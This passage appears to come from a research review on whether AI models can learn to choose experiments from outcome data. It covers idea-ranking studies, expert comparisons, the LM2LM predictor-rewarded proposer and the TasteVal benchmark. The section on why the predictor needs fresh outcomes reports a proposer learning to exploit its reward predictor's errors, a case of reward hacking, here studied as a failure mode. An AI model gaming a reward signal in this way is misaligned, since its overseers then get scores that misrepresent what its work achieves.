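The finished system first searches for older papers on related ideas, or on parts of the new idea, and summarizes the relevant ones. A fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1 (one with further training on a single task) then reads the goal, both ideas and the summaries, and picks the idea it predicts will work better. The system was right on 77.0% of the test pairs, compared with 51.9% for GPT-4.1 with the same search but no fine-tuning. In a smaller test without fine-tuning, the search added 11 points, but only when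 it summarized whole papers instead of abstracts. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on the 6,000 outcomes.

The best version of the model learned from the answers alone, so it gives no reasons that a researcher could check. When Wen and colleagues trained the model to write out its reasoning before answering, its accuracy was only 48.0%. They suspect the reasoning was often unsound because GPT-4.1 had produced it while it was still poor at the task.

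### Why a score can start at 20%

Language models often pick the first option regardless of its content, so Wen and colleagues asked every question twice, swapping the order of the ideas. They counted an answer as correct only if the model picked the winner both times. A model that guesses at random will score 25% on average, and one that always picks the first idea will score zero. A model that picks the same idea in both orders but can't tell which ideas work will score 50% on average.

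*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* uses the same rule for its 11,488 pairs from leaderboards. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, scored 20.13% before fine-tuning on the training pairs and 77.1% after. GPT-5, a far larger model without this training, scored 61.1%.

The rise of 57 points overstates how much the small model learned about research. The model could have gained 30 of those points, going from 20% to 50%, just by learning to ignore the order of the ideas. Only the last 27 points must come from information in the pairs. The untrained GPT-4.1's score of 51.9% may likewise understate how well it judged the ideas. Wen and colleagues call that score no better than guessing, but if the model gave consistent answers on 70% of the pairs, it was right on about 74% of those.

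The leaderboard team assigned every idea to either the training set or the test set, so the model could not memorize an idea's strength from a training pair and reuse it in a test pair. But the team split the ideas within each leaderboard, so the same leaderboards appear in both sets. A model could learn that larger networks tend to win on one leaderboard and apply that to the test ideas there. The team also split the ideas within each period, so some training ideas are as recent as the test ideas. The score of 77.1% measures how well the model judges unfamiliar ideas on leaderboards it was trained on, which is easier than forecasting the next year's results.

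The team also left out pairs with similar scores, keeping only those that differed by roughly one, two or three standard deviations of the scores on that leaderboard. The model was right on 71% of the pairs one standard deviation apart and about 85% of those two or three apart. Researchers often have to choose between ideas whose scores would be much closer.

### Experts who did no better than a coin

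Wen and colleagues compared the system with 25 language researchers, five for each of five topics, such as reasoning and AI agents. Most had published on their topic. The researchers judged 45 pairs of ideas, and the majority vote of the five experts on each topic was right on 22 of them, or 48.9%. The system was right on 29, or 64.4%. Using only the best expert in each topic, chosen after the results were in, would have raised the human score to 60.0%.

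This is a small sample. If the system and the majority vote were equally accurate and made unrelated mistakes, a gap of seven pairs or more would appear about one time in seven. The pairs were also unusually hard, since the system's accuracy on them was 13 points below its average.

The experts spent about nine minutes on each pair and had only the written summaries. They had no practice at the task, while the model had trained on 6,000 pairs in the same format with the answers. A fairer test would first give experts a few hundred practice pairs with immediate feedback, because people develop reliable intuition under those conditions. Jaffe and Sherburn prepared experts more carefully in their test of experiment choice, paying them to study the field for 4 to 16 hours before they began.

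The experts barely agreed with one another. On average, an expert's answer matched the majority of their group 75.1% of the time. Because each expert's own vote counts toward the majority, five people tossing coins would match it 69% of the time, so most of the experts' answers seem to have been close to guesses.

People can also agree strongly and still be wrong. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a web page to random visitors and measures which one works better. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), fifteen practitioners with at least two years of experience predicted the results of 50 such tests and were right 48.5% of the time. Their answers had an intraclass correlation of 0.54, so by the formula for effective sample size, the fifteen were equivalent to about 1.8 independent experts. A majority vote was right on 24 of the 50 tests, because the practitioners shared mistaken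 beliefs about what works.

People seem to do better when they can study a project in detail. In *SciΠvot* (2026), thirteen PhD students and postdocs read the records of projects they had never seen, with an AI assistant to explain them, and chose between two plans for each. They picked the plan the project's senior researcher had preferred in 73.4% of 248 cases. This measures agreement with an expert who may have been wrong, so it can't be compared directly with the other figures. But it suggests that a test based on short summaries leaves out much of what researchers use to judge.

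Beating people at this task is therefore a low bar. A model would be more impressive if it beat researchers who know the code, the data and the last six months of failed attempts.

### Possible shortcuts

A model could also score well without judging the ideas, for example by favoring the newer one, since authors usually report that their own new method won. Wen and colleagues found that their system was about as accurate when the newer idea lost as when it won. The system slightly preferred longer descriptions. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas did not mislead it much.

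They then had a language model suggest hundreds of other shortcuts and tested 289 of them. On average, the system was right on 81.3% of pairs where the shortcut favored the winning idea and 68.5% of pairs where it favored the losing one. So the system may rely on such features a little, but it usually picks the winner even when they favor the loser. It most clearly preferred complex or highly specialized ideas.

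The models trained on leaderboards also remained accurate when the team reworded the winning ideas, though most favored newer ideas on the easiest pairs. One version that had learned to explain its choices sometimes wrote that an idea was better because it was more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates.

### Accuracy on new topics

The strictest test of Wen and colleagues' system used unpublished ideas. Researchers in an earlier study had carried out 35 new ideas for prompting language models, spending an average of 103 hours on each. After removing ties, Wen and colleagues had 33 pairs, each with a new idea and the baseline it was supposed to beat. The system correctly predicted which of the two would do better in 21 pairs, or 63.6%.

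Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that the skill extends beyond published papers. The test also can't distinguish good judgment from a general bias against new ideas. If 21 of the 33 new ideas had lost to the baseline, always picking the baseline would have produced the same score.

The leaderboard team tested its fine-tuned model on 705 pairs from fields other than language, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules. The model scored 45.7%, almost the same as GPT-5 without fine-tuning. This test included pairs with close results, which explains part of the drop. On Wen and colleagues' test pairs, which share no ideas with the leaderboard training set, the model scored 63.4%, and a version trained to reason first scored 67.5%. So some of what the model learned carries over to new machine-learning ideas,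 unless Qwen3, which came out in 2025, had already been trained on some of the test papers.

More training data did not remove this problem. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 497,056 logged runs of programs that AI agents had written for 17 machine-learning competitions. The model reads a program and predicts what it will print, including any error message and its score. On new programs for the same 17 tasks, its prediction matched the real output 77.9% of the time, 37 points more than a much larger model that had not been trained on these runs. On three tasks left out of training, its lead was only 11 points.

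The model learned a great deal about 17 tasks from half a million runs, but much less about machine learning in general. More than half of the programs it trained on crashed, so it partly learned to recognize bugs, which is more an implementation skill than research taste.

Similarly, when the larger model in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* trained only on computer science papers, its accuracy at predicting citations in physics still rose by 6.5 points, about 40% of the gain from training on all fields.

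The table shows how each trained model scores on material close to its training data and on material further from it. Figures in parentheses are for a model without the special training. Scoring rules differ between rows, so scores are best compared within a row.

| Training data | Close to the training data | Further away |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 pairs of ideas from papers | Later papers: 77.0% (51.9%) | Unpublished ideas: 63.6% |
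| 10,619 pairs of ideas from leaderboards | Same leaderboards: 77.1% (61.1%) | Other fields: 45.7% (46.0%) |
| 497,056 program runs | Same tasks: 77.9% (41.1%) | Three new tasks: 53.3% (42.1%) |
| 75,530 pairs of computer science papers | Computer science: 82.7% (73.4%) | Physics: 70.9% (64.4%) |

### What current models predict without special training

Newer models can predict some results without this training. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had three models propose and carry out 288 changes to working solutions for eight small machine-learning tasks. They asked for half the changes to improve the score and half to worsen it, but every proposal had to read like an honest attempt at improvement. Five leading models then predicted the new score from the task, the current code and the proposed change. After failed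 runs and unusable predictions were removed, 269 changes remained.

Bansal and colleagues measured accuracy mainly by R², which is 0 if the predictions are unrelated to the results and 1 if the two fall on a straight line. R² was 0.49 for Claude Opus 5.5, 0.41 for Claude Fable 5.1, 0.38 for GPT-6 Astra, 0.18 for GLM-5.3 and 0.13 for Kimi K3. The models were better at predicting whether a change would help or hurt, with 69% to 82% accuracy. If the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, Opus 5.5's top-ranked idea would give about 70% of the gain of the best idea available.

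These figures may be too favorable, because researchers don't usually choose from a list in which half the ideas were meant to fail. Deliberately harmful changes widen the range of results, which makes good and bad ideas easier to tell apart. On the other hand, Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once, so even a perfect predictor might not have reached a score of 1.

Some correct predictions also required little taste. In a task to predict whether a request for a free pizza would succeed, one proposed change added a column for the giver's username, if known. A giver can only be known if someone gave a pizza, so the column nearly reveals the answer. Opus 5.5 predicted the large improvement almost exactly, while Kimi K3 predicted that the score would get worse. But Opus 5.5 also predicted that a stronger penalty on large weights would seriously harm a system for recognizing dog breeds,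 and the score improved by one standard deviation. GPT-6 Astra, which had proposed that change to worsen the score, also predicted serious harm.

More reasoning helped the three strongest models. From the lowest to the highest reasoning setting, R² rose from 0.35 to 0.49 for Opus 5.5 and from 0.28 to 0.38 for Astra, but it hardly changed for the two weakest models. Including the code for a change also helped the three strongest, though most of these differences could be due to chance. A description of the data with some sample rows helped only Opus 5.5.

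A quick trial can predict results better than any of these methods. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) asked leading models which of two candidate solutions would lead to the better final result. Three models were right on 64.7% to 67.4% of 1,000 pairs, and combining their reasoning raised this only to 69.4%. An AI agent that could spend five minutes running small versions of the candidates was right 78.5% of the time, and with four hours it reached 84.0%.

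### Whether more outcomes help

Premise 3 holds only if judgment keeps improving as outcomes accumulate. Neither study of idea pairs reports accuracy for different amounts of training data, so they show only that training on thousands of pairs is better than training on none. The closest published curves of performance against training data are for related skills, such as predicting citations. *MOOSE-Star* (2026) reports one for finding the earlier work that inspired a discovery. Accuracy rose by a similar amount with each tenfold increase in training examples, up to 100,000. For writing the hypothesis, clear gains began only after about 1,000 examples.

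Better evidence comes from models given outcomes in their prompt. Wang and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5, with and without records of earlier experiments, to predict the effects of untested changes. They scored it by rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order of the changes matches the real one and 0 if the two are unrelated. Records from the same setup raised the average correlation from 0.51 to 0.77. In a separate test with only records from other setups, it rose from 0.63 to 0.73.

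On one setup, raising the reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased the correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding 320 records at the lowest setting increased it to 0.89. All 13 models tested ranked the changes better with records than the best model did without them. Foster and colleagues also found that accuracy kept rising as they showed the model more of a project's earlier solutions and scores.

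Outcomes clearly improve prediction, at least within a familiar setup. But these gains came from numbers of outcomes that a person could also see. A busy researcher could see 320 runs of one setup in a year or two, and 6,000 pairs is about as many results as a scientist reads or hears about in a career. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 had already read far more papers than that, but it scored only 51.9%. The fine-tuned model may have beaten the experts because it predicted each result before seeing the answer, which readers of papers seldom do. That advantage would come from practice with feedback, and it does not show what millions of outcomes would add.

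### Picking a winner and having taste

Even a modestly accurate predictor can save a lot of computing. Suppose 10 of 100 ideas would work, and a model classifies both good and bad ideas correctly 64% of the time. It will select about 39 ideas, of which 6.4 will work, so the success rate rises from one in ten to about one in six. At 77% accuracy, it rises to more than one in four. However, the model will also reject 36% of the good ideas in the first case and 23% in the second.

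Predicting which of two ideas will work better is part of research taste, but the test makes the choice much simpler than it is in practice. Someone else has already chosen the goal, proposed both ideas and decided how to measure success. The score also leaves out how much computing each idea needs and how much a researcher would learn from trying it. A researcher might sensibly prefer a slightly worse idea that needs a tenth of the computing. An experiment that will probably fail can still be the right one to run if its failure would rule out a whole approach.

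A model can also predict which idea works better but misjudge how much better. All five models that Bansal and colleagues tested underestimated large changes. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, the best model predicted about 1.2 on average and the worst about 0.5. A researcher with time for one experiment wants an idea with a large effect, and a model that underestimates large effects will give them too little reason to try an expensive one.

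A model with taste would also have to come up with good ideas, which none of these predictors does. Wen and colleagues suggest training a model to do this by rewarding it for ideas that their predictor rates as likely to succeed.

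## Training a model to propose experiments from a few hundred runs

Lin and colleagues trained a model in much this way in October 2026. Their method, LM2LM, teaches a language model to propose changes to the training recipes of other language models. A predictor scores almost all of the proposals, and the main result needed only 200 real training runs. The work tests whether real outcomes can teach a model what to try, and how many outcomes that takes.

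### The price of real outcomes

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, and the obvious way to score a proposed experiment is to run it. Lin and colleagues calculated what this would cost for a fairly short course of training, with 100 updates to the model. If each update uses 32 research situations and the model makes eight proposals in each, the number of proposals is

100 × 32 × 8 = 25,600.

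Each run takes 45 hours on a B200 chip, so testing them all would take 1,152,000 chip-hours. At the $14.21 per hour they pay, that would cost over $16 million. A million outcomes would cost about $640 million, and each would come from a model with only 486 million parameters.

Real outcomes are easier to collect if the runs are short. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-30B, an open model, on the results of its own ideas. One of their two problems was to speed up the training of a small language model. Each idea got 25 minutes on eight chips, and Qwen3-30B proposed 128 ideas per round for 68 rounds, about 8,700 in total.

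The average idea improved, but the best idea in each round did not. The number of ideas that were versions of two simple changes rose from 51 of the 128 in a round at the start to 119 by the end. One change replaced the formula that keeps the numbers inside a model in a stable range, and the other averaged the model's weights over several points in training. Ideas that followed long reasoning more often crashed and received no reward, so the model learned to reason less and propose safe changes. This is a bad result for research, where one excellent idea is worth more than many slightly better ones. Si and colleagues tried rewarding longer reasoning, penalizing repetition and showing the model earlier results, but stopped after seeing no clear gain in the first rounds.

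They had more success with a search that didn't change the model's weights but put the results of earlier ideas in the prompt. Their other problem was to improve a method for training a small model to solve math problems. Within ten rounds of 50 ideas, the search raised the small model's accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the best student's result in a Stanford course that set the same problem. They had tried about 20 times as many ideas on this problem with reinforcement learning. However, the search used stronger models (two versions of Claude 4.5, and GPT-5), so the comparison doesn't show that prompting is better than training. Two of those three models also stopped improving early.

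Reinforcement learning on real outcomes may work better when the tasks vary. Si and colleagues used a single prompt for each problem, so a safe idea that worked once would keep working. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) presents a 35-billion-parameter model that learned from real results on 5,758 machine-learning tasks, partly by imitating successful programs and partly by reinforcement learning. Its medal average in a separate set of competitions rose from 39.39% to 60.61%. Some of that gain probably came from writing better code rather than choosing better ideas.

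### How LM2LM works

LM2LM uses three models. The *proposer* is Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters and the only one whose weights change. The *builder*, GPT-6 Astra, turns proposals into working code. The *predictor*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, estimates how much each proposal would help.

Wang and colleagues call an outcome predictor of this kind a *research world model*. They used its predictions to choose which experiments to run. Sixteen predictions cost about $6.30, or 5% of the price of a typical experiment in their collection. When the predictor picked 24 experiments over eight rounds, the best gain it found was 15.8% higher if it had first been given records from the same setup. Foster and colleagues also used predictions to guide a research agent, which cut the time it took to reach the same score from 24 hours to about 15.

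Lin and colleagues use the predictions as rewards for training the proposer:

1. They run 100 proposals on 40 training tasks and put the results in the predictor's prompt. Each task specifies a type of language model, its size, its training budget and a standard recipe.
2. The proposer reads a task, along with up to eight earlier changes and their results, and makes eight proposals.
3. The predictor estimates each proposal's gain over the standard recipe.
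4. Reinforcement learning makes the proposals with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.
5. At three points during training, the builder runs some of the proposals that the predictor rates highest, and the results go into the predictor's prompt. The three batches contain 31, 38 and 31 runs.

A large gain on one task may be a small one on another, so the main part of the reward is the predicted gain ĝ divided by τ, limited to between −6 and 6. Here τ is the typical spread of predicted gains on the task or the random variation between runs, whichever is larger. A proposal that the builder can't build gets −6, a repeated proposal ranks below every new one, and unusual kinds of change earn a small bonus. These rules discourage the repetition that Si and colleagues saw.

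What drives the learning is each proposal's *advantage*,

A = R − R̄,

where R is its reward and R̄ is the average reward of the eight proposals. If the average is 1, a proposal with a reward of 3 has an advantage of +2 and becomes more likely, while one with a reward of 0 has an advantage of −1 and becomes less likely. If the predictor is too optimistic by the same amount about all eight, the error cancels out. It only has to put proposals for the same situation in roughly the right order.

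Over 96 training steps, the predictor scored about 24,600 proposals, roughly 123 for each of the 200 real runs. The real runs averaged about 14 chip-hours each, so running every proposal would have cost about $4.8 million. LM2LM cost $56,100, including $16,100 for the reinforcement learning.

### Results on new tasks

Lin and colleagues tested the trained proposer on ten new tasks, which differ from the training tasks in model size or training budget. Seven involve autoregressive models, which write text one token at a time, and three involve diffusion models, which start with hidden tokens and gradually fill them in. They made 78 research situations from these tasks, each with some real results from earlier experiments. Every method proposed four experiments per situation, and Lin and colleagues ran them.

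The table gives the average gain in thousandths of a bit per byte for the autoregressive models and in hundredths of a nat per token for the diffusion models. Both units measure how badly a model predicts text, so a positive gain means the error fell. A harmful proposal is one that made the model worse. The column before the results gives the number of real outcomes each method learned from, excluding those in the test situations.

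| Method | Real outcomes used | Autoregressive: gain | Autoregressive: harmful | Diffusion: gain | Diffusion: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 | −7.94 | 70.4% | −4.18 | 59.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B with records in the prompt | 300 | 4.04 | 40.8% | 4.03 | 13.9% |
| Fine-tuned on all recorded proposals | 0 | −12.19 | 71.5% | −3.09 | 54.2% |
| Fine-tuned on successful proposals only | 300 | −22.95 | 66.5% | −3.72 | 52.8% |
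| GPT-6 Sol | 0 | 6.51 | 52.5% | 1.98 | 38.9% |
| GPT-6 Sol with records in the prompt | 300 | 6.15 | 29.6% | 4.94 | 0.0% |
| LM2LM | 200 | 17.06 | 39.2% | 7.10 | 7.6% |

Before training, most of the proposer's ideas made things worse. After training, its average proposal lowered the error by 1.28% on the autoregressive tasks and 2.15% on the diffusion tasks. It had the highest average gain of any method on both sets of tasks, although it used 100 fewer real runs than the methods with records in the prompt.

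The two fine-tuned models are a weak test of whether fine-tuning can teach taste. One learned to imitate all 300 recorded proposals, good and bad, so it learned nothing from their outcomes. The other imitated only the 114 that had helped, so it could not learn what to avoid or how much each change helped. Both models also learned to copy proposals that Lin and colleagues had sampled from a library without regard to the situation. Wen and colleagues got much better results from fine-tuning, but they used 6,000 pairs and trained their model to predict outcomes, not to propose experiments. LM2LM also changes the proposer's weights, but it compares thousands of the proposer's own attempts.

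Putting records in the prompt gave mixed results. On the autoregressive tasks, the untrained Qwen model's average gain was −7.64 with 100 records, hardly better than with none, but 4.04 with 300. GPT-6 Sol's average gain fell from 6.51 with no records to −1.99 with 100, then rose to −0.70 with 200 and 6.15 with 300. With all 300, it made fewer harmful proposals than with none, but its average was no better. On the diffusion tasks, the 300 records clearly helped GPT-6 Sol.

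Records may help a model judge ideas more than they help it come up with them. GPT-6 Sol proposed badly with 100 to 200 records, but with a similar number it judged well enough to train a smaller model that beat it. This could explain the apparent conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that records improved the predictions of all 13 models they tested, since those models ranked proposals that someone else had written. Their records also came from the same setup as the proposals, while the ones GPT-6 Sol used to propose experiments came from other tasks.

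A simpler way to use the predictor would be to have it pick the best four of 50 proposals written by the untrained model. Lin and colleagues don't report a comparison with this method, so it isn't clear how much of the gain required reinforcement learning.

LM2LM's gains were also uneven. About 79% of its total gain on the autoregressive tasks came from 12 of the 60 situations, all from two tasks with Qwen3 models, where its average gain was 67.58. Without those 12, its average falls to 4.42, compared with 3.09 for the next best method. On the task with a NanoChat model, LM2LM made the model slightly worse on average, and GPT-6 Sol with records beat it in all 17 situations. Across all the autoregressive situations, LM2LM beat GPT-6 Sol with records only 51.7% of the time, so its higher average came from large wins on a few tasks. Situations from the same task are alike, so the 78 situations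 in the test amount to closer to ten independent observations.

It is also hard to tell whether LM2LM avoided the narrowing that Si and colleagues found. The best of its four proposals gained an average of 23.40 on the autoregressive tasks, up from 11.39 before training. But the best of four can improve just because the typical proposal does, and Si and colleagues looked for improvement in a much larger sample, the best of 128 or 256. The gap between the best proposal and the average one shrank from 19.3 to 6.3, which suggests the proposals became more alike in quality.

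### A family of models it had not seen

In the main test, the proposer had trained on other models from the families it was tested on. Lin and colleagues therefore trained another version without any Qwen3 tasks or records and tested it on the two Qwen3 tasks. Its average gain was 53.72, about four-fifths of the full version's. GPT-6 Sol gained 20.19 without records and 21.63 with records from the other families, while the untrained Qwen model gained 3.53 without them and 2.97 with them. Adding records from other families to the prompt therefore helped little, but a proposer trained using them did well.

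One example suggests how lessons carry over from one family to another. During the main training, the predictor favored a Muon-type optimizer for OLMo-3 and Qwen3 but not for NanoChat. The share of proposals that used it rose from 7% to 78% on OLMo-3 and fell to zero on NanoChat. Real runs on the test tasks supported both changes. The optimizer helped in 93% of the OLMo-3 proposals and all the Qwen3 proposals that included it, but it made NanoChat much worse when the untrained model proposed it there. A proposer that had learned from OLMo-3 alone that this optimizer helps would have had a good idea to try on Qwen3.

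This was a fairly easy test of generalization. Two of the families kept in training use the same training text as Qwen3 and the same tests to measure error. Qwen3 also had the most room for improvement, since GPT-6 Sol made large gains on it with no records. Leaving out NanoChat would have been a harder test, because its training text is different and changes that help the other families often hurt it.

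### Why the predictor needs fresh outcomes

Lin and colleagues also trained a version whose predictor kept its first 100 records and never got new ones. They checked how often the predictor put two proposals for the same situation in the right order. Its accuracy fell from 72% at step 16 of training to 37% by step 128, when guessing would have given 50%. When the predictor kept getting new records, its accuracy stayed between 61% and 69%.

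Accuracy can fall below chance because the proposer learns to exploit the predictor's mistakes. In one case, the predictor gave a reward of about +1 to a change in the amount of text in each NanoChat training update, when its real value was about −1.5. None of the first 100 records covered this change. With fixed records, it grew from about 30% of NanoChat proposals to 79% by step 64. In the full version of LM2LM, the first batch of real runs included seven proposals with the change, five of which made the model worse. The predictor then gave the change −1.66, and its share of proposals fell to 8%.

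Fresh outcomes could also look useful only because the two proposers had come to make different proposals. To rule this out, Lin and colleagues had the predictor rank the full version's proposals from step 96 with each set of records. It was right 46% of the time with the original records and 61% with the updated ones.

An accuracy of 61% is still low. Even with fresh records, about a third of the proposals that the predictor encouraged were worse than the average of their group. Training can work with such a poor judge because random mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of proposals, but consistent mistakes don't. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, write a predicted score as

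r̂ = r + b + ξ,

where r is the real score, b is the consistent part of the error (the bias) and ξ is random noise that averages zero. They prove, under standard assumptions, an upper limit on how far the trained agent ends up from the best possible one. The noise adds less to this limit when the training steps are smaller. The bias adds an amount that depends neither on the size of the steps nor on their number, so longer training doesn't remove it.

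Their remedy also uses a small number of real outcomes. They trained agents to compete in machine-learning competitions, scoring every solution with a predictor and running about 10% of the solutions to get real scores. They used the real scores to correct the predicted ones and gave the real scores more weight when the predictions were unreliable. On new competitions, their larger agent beat 18.8% of the human leaderboard on average after training only on real outcomes, 16.1% after training only on predictions, and 21.6% after training on the corrected mixture. Training on the mixture took less than a third of the computing used to train on real outcomes alone.

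Yang and colleagues used an untrained copy of the agent as its predictor, so the agent can't have improved by learning what a stronger model already knew. The Qwen model in LM2LM may have improved partly that way, because GPT-6 Sol was a much better proposer at the start. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the Qwen model ended up ahead of GPT-6 Sol. The competitions also test coding, so they are a weaker test of taste.

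Which real outcomes the predictor gets also matters. With 200 runs in total, LM2LM's average gain on the autoregressive tasks was 17.06 when the second hundred were the ones the predictor ranked highest, 14.76 when they were a random selection of prepared experiments that the predictor had from the start, and 10.84 when they were picked at random from the proposer's current proposals.

One misleading record explains much of the last result. A randomly chosen change replaced part of an OLMo-3 model's attention mechanism, which decides what earlier text the model uses, and happened to improve performance on its training task by 1.43%. The predictor began to favor this change, and by step 96 the change appeared in 53% of the test proposals for OLMo-3, where it usually did harm. The average gain on those tasks fell from 7.39 to −6.37, enough to explain the whole difference between 17.06 and 10.84.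 Although a predictor with only 200 records can correct a mistake after a few runs, it can also learn one from a single run.

### What the 200 runs contributed

Even a scientist who stops experimenting after ten years would complete more than two hundred runs. LM2LM therefore weakens the case that an AI system needs millions of outcomes to choose experiments well. If a few hundred well-chosen runs are enough, the counts in premise 2 matter less than the argument suggests, and seeing more outcomes may give AI only a small advantage in choosing experiments.

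But GPT-6 Sol's predictions drew on a strong prior from pretraining as well as the records of the 200 runs. Wang and colleagues gave the same records to two simple statistical methods that use no prior knowledge of machine learning, which makes it possible to separate the value of the prior from that of the records. The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and real results for each approach.

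| Approach | Records from the same setup | Records from other setups |
|---|---|---|
| Records without a prior (better statistical method) | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Language model without records | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Language model with records | 0.77 | 0.73 |

The two columns use different test experiments, so results can only be compared within a column. Records from the same setup helped slightly more than the prior, but the prior helped much more than records from other setups, where the statistical methods could not identify which lessons still applied. A new research problem is closer to having only records from other setups. A system with 200 records and no prior would probably have learned very little from LM2LM's tasks.

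More outcomes could still improve LM2LM. Its average gain on the autoregressive tasks was 10.85 after 131 real runs, 18.01 after 169, 17.06 after 200 and 19.40 after 236. But the proposer also trained for longer between these measurements, so the gains don't show how much the extra runs added. A version with 2,000 runs would be a better test of premise 3, and at about $200 per run it would cost roughly $400,000. The runs would have to be spread over the course of training, because old records quickly become less useful. By step 64, ranking the full version's proposals using the original 100 was no better than guessing.

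The count of 200 also leaves out earlier work. Lin and colleagues prepared a library of possible changes, with 40 entries for autoregressive models, each describing a change, its expected effects and the evidence for it. The entry on how to lower the learning rate late in training cites 27 earlier runs. The library set which settings the proposers could change and which values were valid, while the training text, model size, budget and tests stayed fixed. The proposers could combine changes and suggest some new variants, but people had already used their taste to decide which kinds of change were worth considering.

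## How models choose experiments compared with human experts

Lin and colleagues compared their proposer only with other models, so their results don't show whether it chooses experiments better than a person would. Jaffe and Sherburn made that comparison in *TasteVal* (October 2026), giving 20 models and 24 human experts the same research problems, budget and programmer. The best model matched the best experts while using less than half the computing. Two other studies from that month found models much weaker, one at inventing a new training technique and the other at picking the best of their own ideas.

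### Separating choice from coding

TasteVal has eight tasks from machine-learning research, such as selecting training text or fine-tuning a model. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that future models can't train on them, but they published the instructions for one they didn't use. In that task, the researcher gets about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages and has to select 500 million of them to train a small model. There are 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin and only 12 million of Zulu, yet every language counts equally in the score. Much of the text is menus, cookie notices and spam. The researcher has to decide which pages to throw out, how often to repeat the Zulu text, and which of these questions to test first.

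The model or person taking the test, called the Researcher, can't write or run experiment code. The Researcher describes an experiment in words, and a model called the Coder carries it out and reports the results without interpreting them. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, and it isn't told whether a person or a model wrote the description. Another model rejects any description so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions. Programming skill therefore can't make up for poor judgment. Separating the roles doesn't seem to hurt models' performance, since Opus 4.8 did about equally well when it wrote its own code.

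Each attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip or 120 hours in total, whichever comes first. Experiments run one at a time, and thinking doesn't count toward the 40 hours. The Researcher sees each submission's score on one dataset, but the final result comes from a second dataset whose scores stay hidden.

The experts had research experience directly related to their tasks and had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two of them attempted each task, without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. The comparison favors the humans because the baseline is their best attempt at each task, while a model's result is its average over six attempts.

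### The compute multiplier

A model and an expert rarely end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn calculate the compute multiplier at the lower of the two final scores. A model that reaches the expert's final score after 20 of the 40 hours gets a multiplier of 40/20, or 2. A model that finishes with a score the expert had reached after 10 hours gets 10/40, or 0.25. They combine the multipliers across tasks with a geometric mean, so a 4 on one task and a 0.25 on another average to 1.

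Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.30, meaning that on average it needed about 17 hours to match what the best expert achieved in 40. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because a model's multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude between tasks and there are only eight tasks, one of which Opus 5.5 refused. Fable 5.1 also refused one task and had a multiplier of 1.68 on the other seven, but its interval includes 1, so it may be no better than the experts. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, while one by an expert cost $9,123, including salary.

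Earlier models were far behind the experts, who matched the final result of o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, with about 7% of its computing budget, or less than three hours. The multiplier doubled every 14.0 months from 2023 until December 2025 and has since doubled every 3.0 months (95% CI 1.7 to 5.0), equivalent to a 16-fold increase in a year.

Final scores improved much more slowly. Jaffe and Sherburn also measured how far each model beat a deliberately weak reference solution, which the models never saw, and divided that by the best expert's margin over the same solution. The resulting share doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, and they found no significant acceleration.

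Both trends can be right because late gains take much more computing than early ones, so a small lead in score can mean a large lead in computing time. Suppose an expert's score grows with the fifth root of computing time, so that going from 20 hours to 40 raises it by only 15%. A model that scores 15% higher than the expert at every moment will reach the expert's 40-hour score in 20 hours, a multiplier of 2. If the expert's progress slows even more toward the end, the multiplier will also rise faster as models approach the expert's level, which could explain part of the acceleration since December. Models now reach a given score much sooner than they did a year ago, but their scores are not doubling every three months.

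### How the models got their scores

Jaffe and Sherburn found no invented methods among 540 final submissions, 30 from each of 18 models. They had Fable 5.0 search the literature and sort the submissions into four classes. *Tuned* submissions followed an existing recipe with adjusted settings, *composed* ones combined several published methods, and *modified* ones changed the structure of at least one of those methods. To count as *invented*, a submission needed a part that did not exist in the literature. A further check of about 1,600 experiments from the best attempts, including failed ones, also found no invented methods.

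But the experts didn't invent anything either. Their submissions were 20% tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. The lack of inventions therefore reflects the limit of 40 hours on one chip more than a weakness of models. Within that limit, combining known methods well seems to separate good attempts from bad ones. Most attempts with a multiplier below 0.5 only tuned a recipe, while most above that level were composed. Newer models also keep finding improvements for longer. Only 21% of GPT-5's attempts got better after the 30th hour, compared with 43% of Fable 5.1's.

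The experts were better than Fable 5.1 at telling a real improvement from a lucky one. In the strongest human attempts, the expert used the first experiment to measure how much the score varied between repeated runs, then ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. TasteVal probably understates this weakness, because its designers chose tasks with little noise in the scoring. Fable 5.1 also packed several training runs into one experiment, so it seldom dropped an idea halfway, while the experts usually changed one thing at a time.

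Jaffe and Sherburn also chose tasks with a clear measure of success, which real research often lacks. To see how much the models depended on it, they made versions of four tasks in which the Researcher knew that a score existed but not how the Coder calculated it. The multiplier of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison is also unfair to the models, because the experts could see the scoring rule when they did the tasks. Both models built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data similar to what it guessed the hidden data was, while Opus 4.5 mostly tested on a set-aside part of the training data, and those results often predicted the real score poorly.

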